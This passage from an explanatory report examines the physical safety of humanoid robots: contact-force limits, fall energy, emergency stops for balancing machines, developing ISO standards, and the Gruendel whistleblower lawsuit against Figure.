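| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 4.2 cm | 42 cm |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 4.4 cm | 44 cm |

With one centimetre of error, even the stiff arm stays within every limit. But at three centimetres, the upper end of Holson's estimate for robots trained by teleoperation, the stiff arm pushes with 150 newtons and exceeds the limits in the first four rows, while the soft arm pushes with 15 newtons.

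The specification also limits pressure, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat palm pressing with the same force. If the plate's rim presses 50 newtons into a quarter of a square centimetre, the pressure is 200 newtons per square centimetre, about the limit for the back of the hand. A human-like hand has a small advantage here because rounded fingers spread force better than the corners of a metal jaw. Carrying an exposed knife blade towards someone is unsafe whatever the force limit.

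A soft arm is less accurate than a stiff one. A two-kilogram pot pulls the soft arm about four centimetres below its commanded position, and the stiff arm only four millimetres, unless the controller knows the pot's weight and compensates. Engineers can also make the arm yield only when it meets something unexpected. The yielding control that opened doors more gently in the Maniformer team's test is software, so an arm of any shape could use it.

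A moving arm can also hit someone who isn't trapped. ISO/TS 15066 models this as a collision between two masses with a spring between them, which gives a peak force of

*F* = *v*·√(*μ·k*), where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

The peak force of an impact depends on the arm's speed and moving mass, and on the mass and stiffness of the body part it hits. The specification treats the chest as a 40-kilogram mass with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre, so an arm with a moving mass of three kilograms, travelling at one metre a second, hits it with a peak force of about 264 newtons. The limit for a brief blow to the chest is 280 newtons, twice the limit for steady pressure. The specification treats the forehead as a 4.4-kilogram mass that is six times as stiff, so the same arm hits it with about 517 newtons. That is about four times the 130-newton limit, which the specification does not raise for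 brief blows to the head.

Human proportions make the safety limits harder to meet, because a robot with them carries trays and pans about a metre above the floor, at the height of a four-year-old's head. Adults carry things at the same height, but they usually know when a child is nearby, and their arms stop on contact. The limits are also based on healthy adults, so a robot that stays within them may still hurt a child or a frail person.

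Limits set for accidental contact are also unsuitable for tasks that require contact. Prather and Keller expect future humanoids to hold people, for example to help an older person out of bed, and they note that the standard for collaborative robots does not cover this. Lifting a 70-kilogram person takes about 690 newtons. One arm pressing at the limit for the back and another at the limit for the thighs would supply only 430 newtons.

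### How much energy a fall releases

An arm can yield, but a falling robot brings its whole weight down. The energy released is roughly

*E* = *m·g·h*

where *m* is the robot's mass, *g* is gravitational acceleration and *h* is the height of its centre of mass. A 65-kilogram robot with its centre of mass at 0.9 metres releases about 570 joules, as much as a ten-kilogram weight dropped from nearly six metres. The formula slightly overstates the energy, because the centre of mass of a robot lying on the floor is still some centimetres up.

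| Machine | Mass | Height of centre of mass | Energy of a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small biped, about the size of a Unitree G1 | 35 kg | 0.7 m | 240 J |
| Light full-size biped | 30 kg | 0.9 m | 265 J |
| Typical full-size biped, kneeling | 65 kg | 0.5 m | 320 J |
| Wheeled humanoid with a heavy base | 80 kg | 0.5 m | 390 J, if it tips over |
| Typical full-size biped, standing | 65 kg | 0.9 m | 570 J |

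The humanoids on the market in Prather and Keller's study averaged 163 centimetres in height and 66 kilograms in weight. A person of that size releases the same energy in a fall, but people put their hands out, try to miss whoever is beside them and have soft bodies. The study group found that all but two makers covered their humanoids in metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. After a serious failure, a robot could trap a pet, a toddler or an older person underneath it.

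Brooks argues that experience with small humanoids gives people false confidence about large ones. If engineers enlarge a robot by a factor *s* in every direction, its mass grows by *s*³. He concludes that a robot twice the size must put eight times as much energy into keeping its balance, which he says puts the possible injuries in a different class. His argument is even stronger for a fall, because the centre of mass also rises by a factor of *s*. The energy released, *m·g·h*, therefore grows by *s*⁴, or sixteen times for a robot twice the size. Real robots differ less in size, and the typical biped in the table releases 2.4 times as much energy in a fall as the small one.

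Brooks is just as worried about the legs. If the motors restore the robot's balance, the legs push the added energy into the ground over the next few hundred milliseconds. If they don't, the legs may swing freely at high speed and hit anyone in the way. A reader of his essay suggested cutting power to the motors as soon as the robot detects a fall. Brooks replied that the limbs would keep their kinetic energy, "like an axe falling on you", so the robot has to stop before it falls.

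Rodney Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size walking robot. He was too close to an early Digit when it fell, and wrote in 2025 that he had not dared go near a walking one since. He doesn't derive the distance, but a rough calculation supports it. A 1.63-metre robot that topples like a plank covers 1.63 metres of floor, and more if its arms are outstretched. From a lean of ten degrees, it takes about a second to land, and a robot walking at one metre a second could come almost a metre closer as it falls. Its head would hit the floor at about seven metres a second.

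A circle with a three-metre radius covers 28 square metres, which is larger than most kitchens, so a household could follow the advice only by leaving the room whenever the robot walked. That would make a home robot much less useful.

Padding helps less with falls than with blows from an arm. A cover that reduces the combined stiffness of robot and body to a quarter halves the peak force of an arm's blow. In a fall, the average force is the energy divided by the stopping distance. If a robot delivered 570 joules to someone pinned to the floor, and padding stopped it over ten centimetres, the average force would be 5,700 newtons, far above any limit in the earlier table. Most falls would deliver only part of that energy to a person, but the padding would still have to be impractically thick.

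Low weight reduces both hazards. 1X's NEO, one of two robots in the study group without a hard shell, weighs about 30 kilograms, so its fall would release less than half the energy of a typical full-size biped's. But a robot that light can't lift a person without toppling towards them. The general-purpose argument depends on combining human height, human strength and a narrow stance, which is the hardest combination to make safe.

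### Stopping a machine that has to keep balancing

Workers around industrial robots rely on the emergency stop. It can cut power to the motors at once, or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut power. Both methods work on a fixed arm because brakes hold its joints in place.

Cutting motor power immediately is dangerous on a biped because it stops the corrections that keep the robot upright. If brakes lock the joints, the robot topples stiffly at full length. If the joints go limp, it folds and lands nearer its own feet, which is safer for someone two metres away but more dangerous for someone it was holding.

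The obvious alternative is a controlled crouch, in which the robot kneels and then cuts its own power. Kneeling reduces the remaining fall energy from 570 joules to about 320, and the knees and toes together form a wider support polygon than the feet alone, so the robot can stay up without power. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's latest humanoid dropping to its knees when a person comes round a corner. This behavior is better understood as a stopping procedure suited to a machine with legs than as fear, the word used in the headline.

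Crouching takes time. A robot can't lower its body faster than gravity pulls it, so a drop of 40 centimetres takes about 0.4 seconds even if the robot brakes as hard as it falls. A gentler crouch might take a second. The distance at which it must start is then

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₖ) + *v*ᵣ·*t*ᵣ + *d*

where *v*ₕ is the speed of the approaching person, *v*ᵣ the speed of the robot, *t*ᵣ the time the robot needs to detect the person, *t*ₖ the time it needs to kneel, and *d* the distance it travels while kneeling. With a person walking at 1.6 metres a second, a robot walking at one, a detection time of 0.2 seconds, a one-second crouch and half a metre of travel, *S* is about 2.6 metres. A person coming round a blind corner may first appear only a metre away. The robot therefore has to slow down before the corner, as a careful forklift driver does.

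A crouch also depends on the balance controller, which may be the part that has failed. If someone presses the button because the robot is thrashing, engineers can't rely on the same software to make it kneel. They could add a second, simpler controller with its own sensors and power supply, but this would make the robot heavier and more expensive.

Kneeling is also the wrong response in some places, such as on a staircase, or at a bedside when the robot has an arm under a patient. Gill-Lakhowal (2026) argues in *Physical AI Safety* that automation teams must define approved exit states for a robot, so that withdrawing its permission to act triggers the right response. An engineer can do this fairly easily for a welding arm, which has one job. A humanoid might be holding a pan of hot oil, a crate or a person's elbow, and each needs a different exit state. Much of this difficulty comes from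 the robot's generality, and a wheeled robot with two arms would share it.

Wheels solve the balance problem if the base is statically stable, although hard braking can still tip the robot. Brooks says that robots with such a base are inherently safer than a machine that can fall when it loses power, but that safety approval is hard to get even for them. X2-N on its two wheels and Atlas balancing on one are not statically stable, and both would fall without power.

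### Safe on average, safe in the worst case

Daniele Pucci, CEO of the humanoid maker Generative Bionics, told Robotics & Automation News that being "clever on average" is not the same as being "safe in the worst case" (*Interview with Generative Bionics CEO*, 2026). His company promotes whole-body touch sensing, so it has an interest in this claim, but the numbers support it.

Engineers commonly require a robot's safety functions, such as its protective stop, to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours, or about 114 years of continuous running. CATL's connector robots, among the most reliable humanoids at work, fail once in every hundred attempts. Few of those failures would endanger anyone, but the standard for safety is far stricter than the standard for useful work.

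Closing that gap by testing alone would take a long time. To be 95 percent confident that the dangerous failure rate is below one in a million hours, a company needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. A thousand robots working 4,000 hours a year would take nine months to log those hours, and retraining the policy would in principle restart the count. Engineers therefore usually place the safety limits outside the learned policy, in simple monitors that cap speed and force regardless of what the policy commands.

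A human-like body makes those monitors more complicated. A fixed six-axis arm has six joints to monitor, and its base doesn't move. Atlas has 56 degrees of freedom, and an arm limit that is safe when it stands still may cause a fall when it swings the arm to recover its balance. A monitor that slows the arm to protect a bystander could make the robot fall on that person.

### Standards for robots that balance

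Rules for industrial robots are mature. The main standard, ISO 10218, was updated in 2025 and has one part on the robot and another on the installation around it. The second part now includes the contact limits from ISO/TS 15066. A robot can share space with people if it keeps its distance and slows as they approach, if it limits its force, or if a person guides it by hand. Under the new edition, a robot is no longer certified as "collaborative" in itself, because safety depends on the whole application, including whether the robot is handing over a sponge or a blade.

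That approach is sensible, but it is awkward for a general-purpose machine. If the assessment covers the job and the place, each new chore needs a new assessment, which adds to the work of teaching the robot that chore.

Prather and Keller's study group found that most existing standards assume a machine is fixed or statically stable. The group called stability the most significant technical and safety barrier to deployment and concluded that extending current requirements would not be enough. It proposed that ASTM, an American standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds.

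ISO is developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers robots with "actively controlled stability", ISO's term for dynamic stability, and had reached consultation on a committee draft by mid-2026. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so the standard should be finished around the middle of 2028. Work on the European version began in January 2026, according to DIN, the German standards body.

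| Standard | Covers | State |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | In force |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance | Committee draft in mid-2026 |
| ISO 26058-1 | Other industrial mobile robots | Working draft |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots, including those in homes | 2014 edition, with a revision drafted to cover service robots more widely |

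None of these standards is specific to human-shaped robots. The draft for balancing robots covers four-legged robots, bipeds and two-wheeled machines, while a separate ISO working draft covers mobile robots that don't need to balance. A wheeled humanoid on a stable base would fall under the second draft, even if its upper body is identical to a biped's.

The balancing standard will also not cover many of the places where companies want humanoids to work. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, while homes fall under standards such as ISO 13482. Factories and warehouses, where it most clearly applies, have so far received only a small share of the humanoids shipped. The standard also excludes robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, so it would not cover a fully teleoperated biped even in a factory.

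*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025. Most concerned physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, yielding on contact and coping with falls. Fewer dealt with cybersecurity, standards or social effects. Cybersecurity also matters to physical safety, because someone who takes over a networked robot could control its arms.

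For now, factories keep robots and workers physically apart. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently writing for Agility, called this normal practice in robotics and said a 24-month plan for a robot that could safely leave its enclosure was conservative. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon. A year later, Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reported that this was getting close. Separation works well, but it removes the main reason for the human shape, which is to fit among people. A specialized machine behind the same fence would often be cheaper.

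### Accidents and a lawsuit

Robots without legs or a human shape can also kill people. Robert Williams, the first person known to have been killed by a robot, worked at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In January 1979 he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle, a specialized machine on wheels, struck him. He was in danger because he had entered a space designed for the machine alone, whereas humanoids are meant to share space with people.

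There is little public evidence about injuries from humanoids, and one of the most detailed accounts comes from a lawsuit. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025), he claims that Figure fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, and that it had rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly.

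Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes Gruendel's complaint, in which he says that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident reports or risk assessments for its robots when he arrived. He says Adcock and the chief engineer approved his safety plan at first but disliked written product requirements. He also says investors saw a fairly comprehensive safety plan, which management then weakened.

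In July 2025, according to the complaint, Gruendel measured how hard a robot could hit. It moved faster than a person could and produced a force "twenty times higher than the threshold of pain", which he calculated was more than twice what would fracture an adult's skull. On another occasion, a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a gash a quarter of an inch deep in the steel door. Gruendel worked on an emergency stop for staff near the robots. He alleges that Figure agreed to the project and then largely abandoned it, and that the company removed a safety feature because someone disliked how it looked.

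Figure denies this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company "terminated" Gruendel "for poor performance" and that his claims are "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". Gruendel says he received a raise of 10,000 dollars a year in July, the day after the impact test. If he can document it, the raise would count against Figure's explanation, but it doesn't rule out a genuine dispute about his work by September.

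The first of his force figures is at least physically plausible. The collision formula gives about 2,600 newtons, twenty times the 130-newton limit, for an arm with a moving mass of three kilograms hitting a forehead at five metres a second. The claim about fractures is harder to check, because the force that breaks a skull depends heavily on where the blow lands and over how large an area. Neither figure describes normal work. A reliable monitor that limits the arm's speed may keep it from ever moving that fast near a person, so the allegations about missing procedures and the abandoned emergency stop matter more.

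The complaint mostly concerns the Figure 02. The soft materials on the Figure 02's successor, announced in October 2025, should reduce the force of a blow from its arm more than the danger of a fall. Gruendel is seeking damages and a jury trial (Ngo 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). No court had ruled on his claims when these reports appeared in November 2025.
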